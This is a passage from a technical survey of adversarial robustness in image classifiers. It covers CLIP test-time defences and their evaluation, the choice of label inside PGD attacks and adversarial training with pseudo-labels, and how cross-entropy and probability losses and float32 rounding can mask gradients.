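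It first makes five altered copies of the image: a mirror image, and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. If f(x) is the embedding of the original and f(xᵢ) that of the i-th copy, the shift caused by each alteration is

dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x).

With a clean image, the five shifts point in scattered directions. With an attacked one, they mostly point the same way, because flipping or rotating an image partly undoes the perturbation. The defence measures this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each shift and the mean shift. If the result is above 0.85, it adds seven times the mean shift to the original embedding and lets CLIP classify the result. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round. This looks like a slip, since it would push the embedding further from the correct class.)

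The test attack was PGD with the true label, ten steps and a budget of 4. Averaged over 13 datasets, defended CLIP classified 80.9% of the attacked images correctly, while undefended CLIP classified only 62.6% of the clean images correctly. Defended CLIP's accuracy on attacked images was the higher of the two on every dataset. The most extreme case is Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Undefended CLIP was right on 15% of the clean photographs and defended CLIP on 66% of the attacked ones, so at least half of all the photographs must have gone from wrong to right after the attack and the correction.

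Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks don't leak, but these attacks did, even though they took ten steps. This is probably because Kurakin's network had to learn to recognise a perturbation from examples, while the CLIP defence only has to estimate which way the attack moved the embedding and move it back. According to *ATAC*, an untargeted attack moves the embedding away from the true class by the easiest route, so reversing that route leads towards the true class.

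To test this, *ATAC* varied the attack on the six datasets from the previous section, where undefended CLIP's clean accuracy averages about 61%.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, true label, budget 4 | 0.03% | 81.4% |
| PGD, true label, budget 127.5 | 0.00% | 88.7% |
| PGD, true label, stopped at the first error | 0.03% | 54.1% |
| Feature-distance attack, no label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
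| Targeted attack on a wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

A budget of 127.5 lets each pixel move by half its full range, and the defended model did even better against it. Under the last three attacks, average accuracy fell below the clean level. *ATAC* reports that the surplus over clean accuracy disappeared completely, but on DTD, a set of texture photographs, accuracy under the early-stopped attack was still 49.7%, compared with about 41% on clean images.

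These results fit the explanation, although each of the three attacks changes more than the label information. The label-free feature-distance attack is also weaker. It fails on 10.0% of images even with no defence, so some of the 37.5% reflects failed attacks rather than a working defence.

The early-stopped attack still uses the true label, but it moves the embedding less. On an image that CLIP already misclassifies, it stops almost immediately and leaves the defence very little to reverse. That alone could remove most of the surplus, because the surplus has to come from images that CLIP misclassifies when clean.

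The targeted attack is the most informative of the three because it succeeds against the defence and is still nearly as effective as true-label PGD against undefended CLIP. Reversing it moves the embedding away from the chosen wrong class, but this doesn't identify the correct class.

### What the predicted label would change

*ATAC* did not test the pseudo-label target, but the two-pixel example from the first section shows what to expect. There the model mistakes a dog for a cat at (0.5, 0.5), and the oracle attack moves the input to (0.6, 0.4). Suppose a defence estimates this movement perfectly and moves the input back by twice the distance. The input ends up at (0.4, 0.6), where the model predicts dog. Together, the attack and the defence have corrected the model's error on the clean input.

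The pseudo-label attack moves the same picture to (0.4, 0.6), which corrects the prediction, but the defence then moves it back twice as far, to (0.6, 0.4), where the model predicts cat again. If the picture had shown a cat, both attacks would have moved it to (0.4, 0.6), and the defence would have restored the correct prediction in both cases.

A defence can still reverse an attack built from the predicted label, but the reversal can recover only the model's original prediction. A defence that works purely by reversal can therefore do no better than clean accuracy against such an attack. A perturbation built from the true label can lead the defence to the right answer on every image, including those the model gets wrong.

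Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, ran this comparison on a similar defence for CLIP. Their defence makes 31 altered copies of each image and, from the 32 embeddings of the copies and the original, keeps the 16 that give the most confident predictions. If the shifts agree closely enough, it moves the embedding by 2.5 times the mean shift. The table gives averages over six datasets for three versions of CLIP.

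| Version of CLIP | Clean images, no defence | True-label PGD, with defence | Predicted-label PGD, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.3% | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.5% | 89.5% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.5% | 92.4% | 66.8% |

When the attack used the predicted label, accuracy was just below the clean level in all three cases, as the argument implies. The clearest example is ViT-B/16 on aircraft photographs. Undefended CLIP classified 27% of the clean photographs correctly. The defended version classified 72% correctly after an attack that used the true label and 26% after one that used the predicted label.

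The settings of the two attacks don't match perfectly. For the two ViT models, the true-label attack had a budget of 4. The paper gives the predicted-label attack's budget as 4 in one place (for ViT-B/16) and as 1 in another. For ResNet-50, both attacks had a budget of 1, but the true-label attack took 10 steps and the predicted-label attack took 100. These differences seem unlikely to explain gaps of 26 points or more, especially since the results with the predicted label are so close to clean accuracy every time.

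Liu and colleagues also compared the direction of the correction with the direction from the attacked embedding back to the clean one, and with the direction to the average embedding of correctly classified images in the true class. Under true-label PGD, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95 for the first and 0.91 for the second, where 1 means the same direction. Accuracy also depended on the length of the correction. Moving as far as the mean shift gave an average accuracy of 34.8% over 15 datasets and three attack settings, while moving 2.5 times as far gave 92.1%.

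Using the predicted label weakened the attack only slightly against undefended CLIP. The three versions kept between 2.9% and 5.9% accuracy, so the attack can have corrected at most 9% to 15% of their natural errors. With the defence in place, the predicted label was a much better choice for the attacker than the true label.

### Leaving misclassified images alone

Another way to remove the surplus is to attack only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) do this with CLIP in *ReACT-CLIP*, and pass the other images to the defence unchanged. They treat the surplus as a reporting artefact, because the defence gets credit for correcting errors that the attack helped it to correct. Under this rule, none of the defences in their main comparison scored above undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. Their own came closest, with 58% to 61% for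 budgets from 1 to 16.

Results from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, are consistent with this. On the same six datasets, the *ATAC* defence scored 81.4% under PGD but only 60.2% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4. The 60.2% almost exactly matches undefended CLIP's clean accuracy, probably because AutoAttack's usual code skips any image that the model already misclassifies. The defence by Liu and colleagues similarly fell from 92.4% under PGD to 69.8% under AutoAttack.

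Skipping these images removes the same surplus as using the predicted label. Of the two methods, an attacker without true labels can use only the predicted label, and the resulting score also counts any wrong predictions that the attack corrects.

Neither method changes the perturbation on images that the model gets right, so a defence can still find the direction of the attack and reverse it. This is probably why the accuracy that Malik and colleagues reported stayed close to 60% as the budget rose from 1 to 16, while the accuracy of undefended CLIP fell from 3.4% to almost zero.

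### An attacker who knows about the defence

All the attacks on CLIP described so far target CLIP alone, and the defence then corrects the result. This is realistic if the attacker can download CLIP but doesn't know what else the operator runs. An attacker who does know can include the defence when calculating the gradient.

*ATAC* tested its own defence against two such attacks, both with the true label and a budget of 4. The first raises CLIP's loss and tries to prevent the correction by keeping the shifts of the altered copies scattered, so that their agreement stays below the threshold. The second tries to make the correction lead to a wrong class. It makes the shifts agree, so that the defence applies the correction, and raises the loss of the corrected output.

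On six datasets, 76.7% of images were still classified correctly after ordinary PGD, 24.3% after the first attack and 7.2% after the second. The first attack was probably less effective because its two objectives conflict. Pushing the embedding away from the true class tends to make the shifts agree.

*ATAC* describes the remaining accuracy of 7.2% as non-trivial, and it is higher than the 1.3% that an earlier defence kept under a comparable attack. But it is far below the accuracy of undefended CLIP on clean images from these datasets, which is about 60%. Using the true label did not noticeably weaken the attack here. It was a disadvantage when the attack ignored the defence and moved the embedding in a direction that the defence could reverse.

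## Predicted labels inside adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the trainer first attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The objective is

min_θ average[ max L_θ(x′, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x′ can be any image within the perturbation budget of the clean input x, and the average runs over the training images. PGD usually does the inner maximisation, often with about ten steps per image.

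Adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) points out that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on nearly 100% of its training images but only 46% of new ones. Extra images are cheap to collect from the web but expensive to label. An unlabeled image has no y, so the trainer has to use a prediction instead.

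### One label, two uses

The label y directs the attack and is also the answer that the network learns to give for the attacked image. A wrong predicted label does different harm in each use, as the two-pixel example from the first section shows. In that example, the model mistakes a dog for a cat, and the cross-entropy loss on the clean input is 1.10 for dog and 0.60 for cat. The table gives the loss after an FGSM step with a budget of 0.1.

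| Attack pushes away from | Network learns | Loss after attack | Effect of training on this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (true) | dog (true) | 1.57 | strong correction of the error |
| cat (predicted) | dog (true) | 0.74 | weaker correction than from the clean input |
| cat (predicted) | cat (predicted) | 0.94 | error spreads to nearby inputs |
| dog (true) | cat (predicted) | 0.37 | very little to learn |

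If only the label used for the attack is wrong, as on the images that Kurakin and colleagues' predicted-label network misclassified, the training example becomes too easy. If the label the network is trained to output is wrong, the network learns a mistake. With unlabelled images, the usual case is the third row, where both labels are wrong. Training on these examples still has some value, because the network learns to give the same answer for all inputs close to the image.

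### Attacking the whole prediction

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed that the attack use the network's full list of probabilities instead of a single predicted class. Their main goal was better accuracy on ordinary images when few training images have labels, rather than resistance to attack. The derivation below follows the longer account in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017).

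Let p₁, …, pₘ be the network's probabilities on the clean input x, and q₁, …, qₘ its probabilities on the changed input x + r. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(r) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₘ log(pₘ/qₘ).

D is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. The attack looks for the change r, of Euclidean length at most ε, that maximizes D. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce D at that r, treating the clean probabilities p as constants. The full loss adds the average of D over all images to the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labelled ones.

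FGSM can't find this r because the gradient of D is zero at the clean input. The derivative of D with respect to the k-th logit of the changed input is qₖ − pₖ. At the clean input q equals p, so these derivatives are all zero, which makes the gradient zero for every pixel. A hard pseudo-label avoids this problem because its cross-entropy loss has the derivative qₖ − tₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. This is zero only if the network is completely certain. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at the clean input is (0, 0) for the divergence and (−1.81, 0.99) for the cross-entropy loss with the label cat.

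Since D is at its minimum when r = 0, the method looks for the direction in which D curves upwards most steeply. Close to the clean input,

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D. The best r of length ε lies along the dominant eigenvector of H, which is the one with the largest eigenvalue. An image with thousands of pixels has a Hessian with millions of entries, so Miyato and colleagues never compute it. They use power iteration instead:

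1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance ξ along d (they use 0.000001) and compute the gradient of D there. Because the gradient at the clean input is zero, this new gradient is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then set r = εd.

Each round multiplies d by H, which stretches the part of d along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest, so d turns towards that eigenvector unless it starts exactly perpendicular to it. In the two-pixel example, the dominant eigenvector is (−0.84, 0.54). A start of (0, 1), which changes only pixel b, becomes (−0.74, 0.68) after one round and (−0.83, 0.56) after two.

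One round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, Miyato and colleagues measured test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four rounds. They infer that one eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and warn that this may not hold for every network and dataset. In a smaller network, using the random direction without any iteration gave an error of 18.6%, compared with 14.9% after one round.

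However, the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If the search in the two-pixel example starts from (1, 0), it converges to (0.84, −0.54), the opposite of the earlier result. A move of 0.2 in the earlier direction lowers the probability of cat from 0.55 to 0.32 and changes the prediction to dog. The same move in the opposite direction raises the probability of cat to 0.75. The divergence is almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.10 respectively. Either direction therefore works for training a model to make smooth predictions, but only the first helps an attacker change the prediction.

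### TRADES and the return to a hard label

TRADES, the training method behind the robust CIFAR-10 model in the second section, uses the same divergence with labelled images. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, write its loss for one image as

L(x, y) + λ · max D(x, x′).

The true label y appears only in the first term, which is computed on the clean image. The attack in the second term moves the prediction away from the network's current probabilities without using y. The weight λ sets how much stable predictions count relative to accuracy on clean images. TRADES uses PGD with several steps because it is meant to make the network robust. It starts from a random point near the clean image because the gradient is zero at the clean image itself.

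The second term can be computed for unlabelled images too. Uesato and colleagues explain why this should help. A prediction on an attacked image can be wrong only if it was already wrong on the clean image or if the attack changed it. Therefore

error under attack ≤ clean error + share of predictions that an attack can change.

The last term is the "prediction change" criterion from the first section, and it can be measured without labels. It is also the larger term. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 46% of attacked ones. Its error under attack was therefore 54%, of which 13 points came from clean errors and 41 from changed predictions.

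In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues train the network to keep its probabilities on the attacked image close to those on the clean image, as TRADES does. Their attack runs PGD against a single label, the network's top class on the clean image, instead of maximising the divergence. This worked better in their experiments. They suspect that the zero gradient is one reason, and that another is that a random start may land where the network is more confident in its predicted class. The gradient of the divergence then pushes that confidence even higher, as in the two-pixel example, whereas a hard label always pushes it down. They don't give figures for this comparison, and they acknowledge that the random start had worked well for TRADES.

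They also found that the clean probabilities have to stay constant while the weights change. Otherwise the network can bring the divergence to zero by giving every class the same probability on every unlabelled image. When they let the clean probabilities change, the network did this, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance even on clean images. TRADES doesn't need this precaution because its images have true labels, and its loss on those labels penalises uniform predictions.

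### Fixed and online targets

In the method just described, the target for each image changes as the network learns, so Uesato and colleagues call it an online target. Their alternative is a fixed target. An ordinary classifier, separate from the network under attack, is trained on the labelled images and assigns each unlabelled image a pseudo-label once. Adversarial training then treats these pseudo-labels as true. A third method combines the two.

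| Method | Attack moves away from | Network learns on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | true label | true label |
| Virtual adversarial training, TRADES | network's own clean probabilities | network's own clean probabilities |
| Online targets | network's own top class | network's own clean probabilities |
| Fixed targets | separate classifier's label | separate classifier's label |
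| Combined | separate classifier's label | that label and the network's own clean probabilities |

Yair Carmon and colleagues independently developed robust self-training at about the same time. It also labels the unlabelled images once, but then trains with the TRADES loss, so the pseudo-label is the training target for the clean image and the attack doesn't use it.

Uesato and colleagues tested the combined method on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8, robust accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all 36,000 images had true labels and 32.5% for the best existing method using only the 4,000 labelled images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding figures were 84.4%, 86.2% and 66.0%. Uesato and colleagues report that the unlabelled images produced over 95% of the improvement that labelled images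 would have, but the figures above work out to about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. With fewer labelled images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.9% (2,000 labels) and 47.7% (1,000 labels).

With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, fixed targets gave clearly better results than online targets. On SVHN, or with few unlabelled images, the two were about equal. Online targets still beat a version of virtual adversarial training that took a single FGSM step, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. Miyato and colleagues had needed only one round of their search, but they were aiming for accuracy on clean images, and robustness seems to require a stronger attack during training.

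Uesato and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified problem with two classes, in which each input is a list of d numbers scattered around θ\* for one class and −θ\* for the other. Their method uses a single labelled example to assign rough labels, +1 or −1, to m unlabelled inputs. It then multiplies each input by its label and averages the results to get a linear classifier. Roughly speaking, the wrong labels shorten this average more than they change its direction. If the scatter isn't too large, the classifier has an error of at most 1% under attack, with high probability, once m exceeds a constant times ε²√d. The best known method needs that many labelled examples, up to a constant factor.

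The benefit of web images was more modest. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, selecting them from a large unfiltered collection because a classifier confidently assigned them to one of the ten classes. Robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 56.3%, against 52.6% for TRADES. But most of this gain depended on a much deeper network. With the same architecture as TRADES, the extra images added only 0.8 points, and using 500,000 images instead of 200,000 lowered accuracy to 49.0%.

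### How much wrong labels matter

Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the fixed targets from 7% to 48% by training the labelling classifier on fewer images, from 20,000 down to 500. They then trained robust networks on 4,000 images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the label error rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used only the labelled images. Ordinary training was far more sensitive to label error, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point.

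Their explanation is that the unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, and a wrong label can do that almost as well as a right one. This is the third row of the first table in this section. The experiment fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how much harm each use of the label did, because each wrong label both directed the attack and served as the answer the network was trained to give.

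Zhang and colleagues came to a seemingly opposite conclusion in the same year, that the quality of the pseudo-labels was the bottleneck. In their version of robust self-training, the labelling classifier was right on about 73% of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and 82% of unlabelled SVHN images. They replaced it with a pair of networks that learn to agree on the unlabelled images. Each network also trains on adversarial examples made against the other, which keeps the two from becoming identical and repeating the same mistakes. This raised label accuracy to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and between 89% and 92% on SVHN. Networks trained on the better labels were more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

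The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A label accuracy of 73% is an error rate of 27%, just outside the range where Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. Zhang and colleagues also used smaller networks, so the harm could differ.

Their TRADES results help to separate the label's role in the attack from its role as a training target. Better pseudo-labels improved robust accuracy with TRADES as well as with ordinary adversarial training. Since the attack in TRADES doesn't use a label, a wrong pseudo-label can do direct harm there only as a training target. It can still affect the attack indirectly by changing the network being attacked.

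A later paper, *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022), used even weaker information in the form of complementary labels, each of which names one class that an image does *not* belong to. The simplest approach that worked was to train an ordinary classifier on these labels, use it to predict a class for every training image, and then run adversarial training on the predictions. The table compares this with adversarial training on true labels.

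| Dataset | Labels in adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 78.1% | 47.4% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | predicted | 65.0% | 42.5% | 38.9% |
| SVHN | true | 92.0% | 53.9% | 47.1% |
| SVHN | predicted | 90.6% | 53.9% | 47.3% |

On CIFAR-10, using predicted labels lowered clean accuracy by 13 points but lowered accuracy under either attack by less than 5. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' finding that label errors do less damage to robustness than to clean accuracy. On SVHN, robustness did not fall. The paper suggests that a few wrong labels may even help, but the difference of 0.3 points under AutoAttack is too close to the variation between runs to support that.

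The same paper measured the quality of the attack separately by comparing two attacks on one network trained on true labels. One attack used the true label, and the other used a loss built only from complementary labels. The second attack moved the images in different directions and lowered the probability of the true class by less. This is because it targets the total probability of all the classes that an image might belong to, nine out of ten on CIFAR-10, and lowering that total doesn't necessarily lower the probability of the true class.

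The proposed remedy starts with a small perturbation budget and gradually raises it, while shifting the loss from all classes to the one the network currently rates most likely, based on a running average of its predictions. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.9% to 40.3%. However, the shift changes the training target as well as the attack's label, so the improvement can't be attributed to a better attack alone.

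### Changing only the attack's label

*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, from November 2025, comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two labels. In domain adaptation, a network learns from labelled images of one kind, such as product photographs, and has to classify unlabelled images of another kind, such as clip art. The method first trains an ordinary network and freezes it as a teacher. It then trains a second network, the student, to match the teacher's clean-image probabilities on both clean and attacked images. The attack normally pushes away from the teacher's predicted label. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with attacks that pushed away from the true label, and kept the teacher's probabilities as the student's training targets.

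They did this on Office-Home, a set of 15,500 images in 65 classes and four visual styles. Each of the 12 pairings of a source style with a different target style is one task, and the table shows the averages over all 12.

| Attack label during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| True | 66.9% | 66.8% |

Under attack, the networks trained with true labels did better on six tasks, by up to 1.8 points, and worse on the other six, by up to 1.1 points. The paper concludes that predicted labels are good enough for generating the training attacks, because attacks that use them still produce examples that the network misclassifies.

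The teacher was right on only 68.9% of the clean images, so the two kinds of label differed on about three images in ten, and the result can't be explained by their being nearly identical. But the student was learning to copy the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. A student that copied them faithfully would get those images wrong whichever label the attack used. The third and fourth rows of the first table show this difference in labels, and the network learns "cat" for a picture of a dog in both. The attack's label could therefore affect the score mainly through what the student learned about other images. The experiment shows that this indirect effect was small, but it doesn't show what the attack's label would do if the taught answers were correct, as they were in the 2016 ImageNet experiments.

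The test may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. The researchers trained and tested on the same target images, although the training answers never came from the true labels. Resisting attacks on training images is much easier than resisting them on new ones, as Mądry and colleagues found with their network. The test attack also looks weak. It used the true label, a budget of 0.1 and 40 steps, each half the size of the budget, yet the undefended teacher classified 34.5% of the images correctly. AutoAttack cut that to 18.5%. With each kind of training label, the student was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones in four of the 12 tasks. The paper gives AutoAttack results only for the students trained with predicted labels, which averaged 63.4% accuracy.

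Changing the teacher had a much larger effect. On Office-31, a smaller dataset of the same kind, the researchers trained a teacher on the true labels of the target images. The student's clean accuracy rose from about 88% to 100%, and its robustness improved too. The 100% accuracy is weak evidence about performance on new images, since the teacher was trained on the same labels used to test the student, but it shows how closely the student's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the labels it learns from.

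## Raw probability and its logarithm on a single input

The attacks so far differ mainly in the label they push away from. Nearly all of them use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. An attacker could instead drop the logarithm and use the raw-probability loss, −p. Both losses rise as p falls, so maximising either one means minimising p. Whether the choice matters on a single image depends on how the attack uses the gradient.

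### Same direction, different length

By the chain rule, the derivative of log p with respect to any pixel is the derivative of p divided by p. Therefore

∇ₓ log p = ∇ₓp / p.

Since p is a positive number, dividing by it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. The cross-entropy gradient is 1/p times as long as the raw-probability gradient, so it is twice as long at p = 0.5 and a thousand times as long at p = 0.001.

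In the two-pixel example from the first section, the model gives cat a probability of 0.55. When the attack tries to move the image away from cat, the gradient is (−1.81, 0.99) for the cross-entropy loss and (−0.99, 0.54) for the raw-probability loss. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves the image to (0.4, 0.6) with either loss.

The same is true of PGD. If two runs start from the same point and use only the sign of the gradient, they take the same first step. That brings them to the same point, so they take the same second step, and likewise for every later step. Attacks with a Euclidean budget usually rescale each gradient to length 1 instead of taking its sign, which also removes the factor 1/p.

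*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks. Its gradient attack, Auto-PGD, takes sign steps for a per-pixel budget and normalised steps for a Euclidean one. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if the loss has risen in fewer than 75% of recent steps or the best loss has stopped improving. These rules depend only on which of two loss values is higher, and −p and −log p always rank two points the same way. In exact arithmetic, Auto-PGD would therefore follow the same path with either loss.

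The same is true of any loss that depends on the image only through p and rises smoothly as p falls. One such family is the Tsallis form of cross-entropy, (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q), which equals 1 − p when q = 0 and approaches −log p as q approaches 1. Every value of q in between would give the same sign step on a single prediction. *TsallisPGD* (2026) uses a Tsallis loss to attack segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, but there one perturbation has to change many predictions at once.

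The choice between p and log p matters if the attack uses the gradient's length. Plain gradient ascent does, because it adds a fixed multiple of the gradient to the image. Attacks that weigh the loss against a penalty on the size of the change also use the length. The same is true of attacks that add up gradients, either from several inputs or from several steps, as momentum and the Adam optimiser do.

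### How strongly each loss pushes

The length depends partly on how p responds to the logits. If z is the label's own logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, then log p = z − log S. The derivative of log S with respect to z is exp(z)/S, which is p itself. This gives

∂(log p)/∂z = 1 − p

and, after multiplying by p,

∂p/∂z = p(1 − p).

With respect to the logit of another class k, the derivative of log p is −pₖ and the derivative of p is −p·pₖ. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, so all of these derivatives are tiny when 1 − p is tiny.

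Suppose a three-class model outputs logits (4, 2, 0). The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0. The table shows the derivative for each choice of label.

| Label's logit | Probability p | Logarithm, 1 − p | Raw probability, p(1 − p) | Ratio, 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.883 | 0.104 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 63 |

The derivative of the logarithm grows steadily towards 1 as p falls. The derivative of the raw probability peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and shrinks on either side. At p = 0.999999, both are about 0.000001. At p = 0.000001, the derivative of the logarithm is almost 1, while that of the raw probability is again about 0.000001.

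### Starting from a low probability

An untargeted attack on a correctly classified image usually starts with p high and pushes it down. The prediction has changed by the time p is close to zero, so it hardly matters that the gradient of the raw probability is small there. In a targeted attack, p is the probability of the target class, which usually starts close to zero, where this gradient is small.

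Suppose there are only two classes, with logits 10 apart, and each step of plain gradient ascent changes this gap by the derivative above. The table shows how many steps the attack needs to change the prediction.

| Attack | Starting p | Steps with log p | Steps with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, lowers the predicted class | 0.99995 | about 22,000 | about 22,000 |
| Targeted, raises the other class | 0.00005 | 11 | about 22,000 |

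An attack that uses only the sign of the derivative and changes the gap by 1 at each step needs 11 steps in all four cases. A bigger multiplier would speed up the slow attacks at first. But the raw-probability derivative grows more than 5,000-fold by the time the prediction changes, so a multiplier large enough for the first step would be far too large for the last.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, followed the cross-entropy gradient through a targeted attack. While the model is confident in some other class, the attack lowers that class's logit and raises the target's, both at nearly full strength. The gradient shrinks as the target gains probability and vanishes once the model is confident in the target. They set the threshold for "confident" at 90%, but the derivative there is still 0.1, so the gradient keeps fading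 beyond that point.

They also ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, the attack needed 114 steps on average with the cross-entropy gradient and 80 with its sign. When they instead rescaled each step so that the pixels changed by the same total amount, the attack averaged 55 steps with the gradient and 116 with its sign, so the sign had seemed faster only because its steps were larger.

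They did not test the raw-probability loss. By the identity above, it would also have needed 55 steps on average with the rescaling, ignoring rounding, because the rescaling removes the gradient's length. With the constant multiplier, it would probably have been much slower than cross-entropy, because a typical target class starts with a very low probability.

The logarithm also helps an attacker who can see only the model's output probabilities. *ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that estimates the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the output changes. The paper calls the logarithm "essential" to this attack because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. In the two-class example, narrowing the logit gap from 10 to 9 raises the target's probability only from 0.00005 to 0.00012, which is easy to miss. The difference between the two log-probabilities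 equals the logit gap, so it changes by 1.

Once the target class dominates, the gradients of both losses shrink toward zero, since both derivatives contain the factor 1 − p. This doesn't matter if the attacker only wants to fool the model whose gradients they are using, but a larger lead for the target's logit may help the attack transfer to other models. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) points out that cross-entropy stops increasing this lead after several steps. *S⁴ST* (2024) lists ways around the problem, including raising the target's logit directly and softening the cross-entropy loss.

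### When the gradient rounds to zero

In exact arithmetic, taking the sign makes the length irrelevant, since even a tiny nonzero number has a sign. But most attacks run in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant digits. This limited precision causes two problems as the label's logit moves further ahead of the others.

At a lead of about 17, the other classes share less than 0.0000001 of the probability, and the computer rounds p to exactly 1. The factor 1 − p then becomes zero, although the other classes' probabilities are still accurate. The gradient therefore loses the part that lowers the label's logit but keeps the part that raises the other logits, so it can point in the wrong direction. At a lead of about 103, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero.

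The two-pixel classifier can show both problems. Multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than 1 makes it more confident without changing any prediction. The next table shows the results of FGSM at (0.5, 0.5), with cat as the label and a budget of 0.1.

| Logits multiplied by | Cat's lead over dog | Computed gradient | Pixels after FGSM | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (−1.81, 0.99) | (0.4, 0.6) | dog |
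| 40 | 20 | (0, 0.00000025) | (0.5, 0.6) | cat |
| 250 | 125 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | cat |

In the second row, the exact gradient is (−0.00000033, 0.00000025). A step based on its signs would have changed the prediction to dog, but rounding turned the first number into zero, so the attack changed only one of the pixels. In the third row, the attack didn't change the image at all. All three classifiers make the same predictions everywhere and are equally easy to fool, but an evaluator who relied on this attack would conclude that the second and third were robust. Dropping the logarithm wouldn't help, because the raw-probability gradient contains the same factor 1 − p.

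The problem arises only when the attack's label is the predicted class. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows that for any other label, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits stays large as the logits grow, approaching 1 for the predicted class and −1 for the attack's label.

### A network that only looked robust

Croce and Hein found a real case in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD, using the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.031 on a 0–1 pixel scale, and repeated the attack after dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits made it far more successful.

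On the full test set, they found that the network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was exactly 78.94% under all six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. One would expect this agreement if the images that survived had no usable gradient, since the step size makes no difference when there is no direction to step in. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.2%, so they had not been misled, but someone who ran only standard PGD would have overestimated the network's robustness by almost 39 points.

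Cross-entropy did even worse on another network in the same comparison. That network's accuracy was 89.5% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein didn't repeat the rescaling experiment on this network, so rounding may not be the cause.

A defender can create the problem on purpose. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this after training by dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature. A temperature far below 1 makes the model extremely confident without changing any predictions. A temperature far above 1 makes it extremely unconfident, which can also disrupt an attack. This may help explain the second section's finding that over- and underconfident models are harder to attack by standard methods. An attacker who can see the logits can undo the defence by rescaling them.

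### The same failure in ordinary networks

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that undefended networks can have this problem too. Large weights produce large gaps between logits, and ordinary training does little to prevent large weights unless it penalises them. In one small CIFAR-10 network, many of the images that withstood FGSM had a loss below 10⁻⁸. An attack without access to the network's gradients did better than one with access, a common sign that the gradients are misleading.

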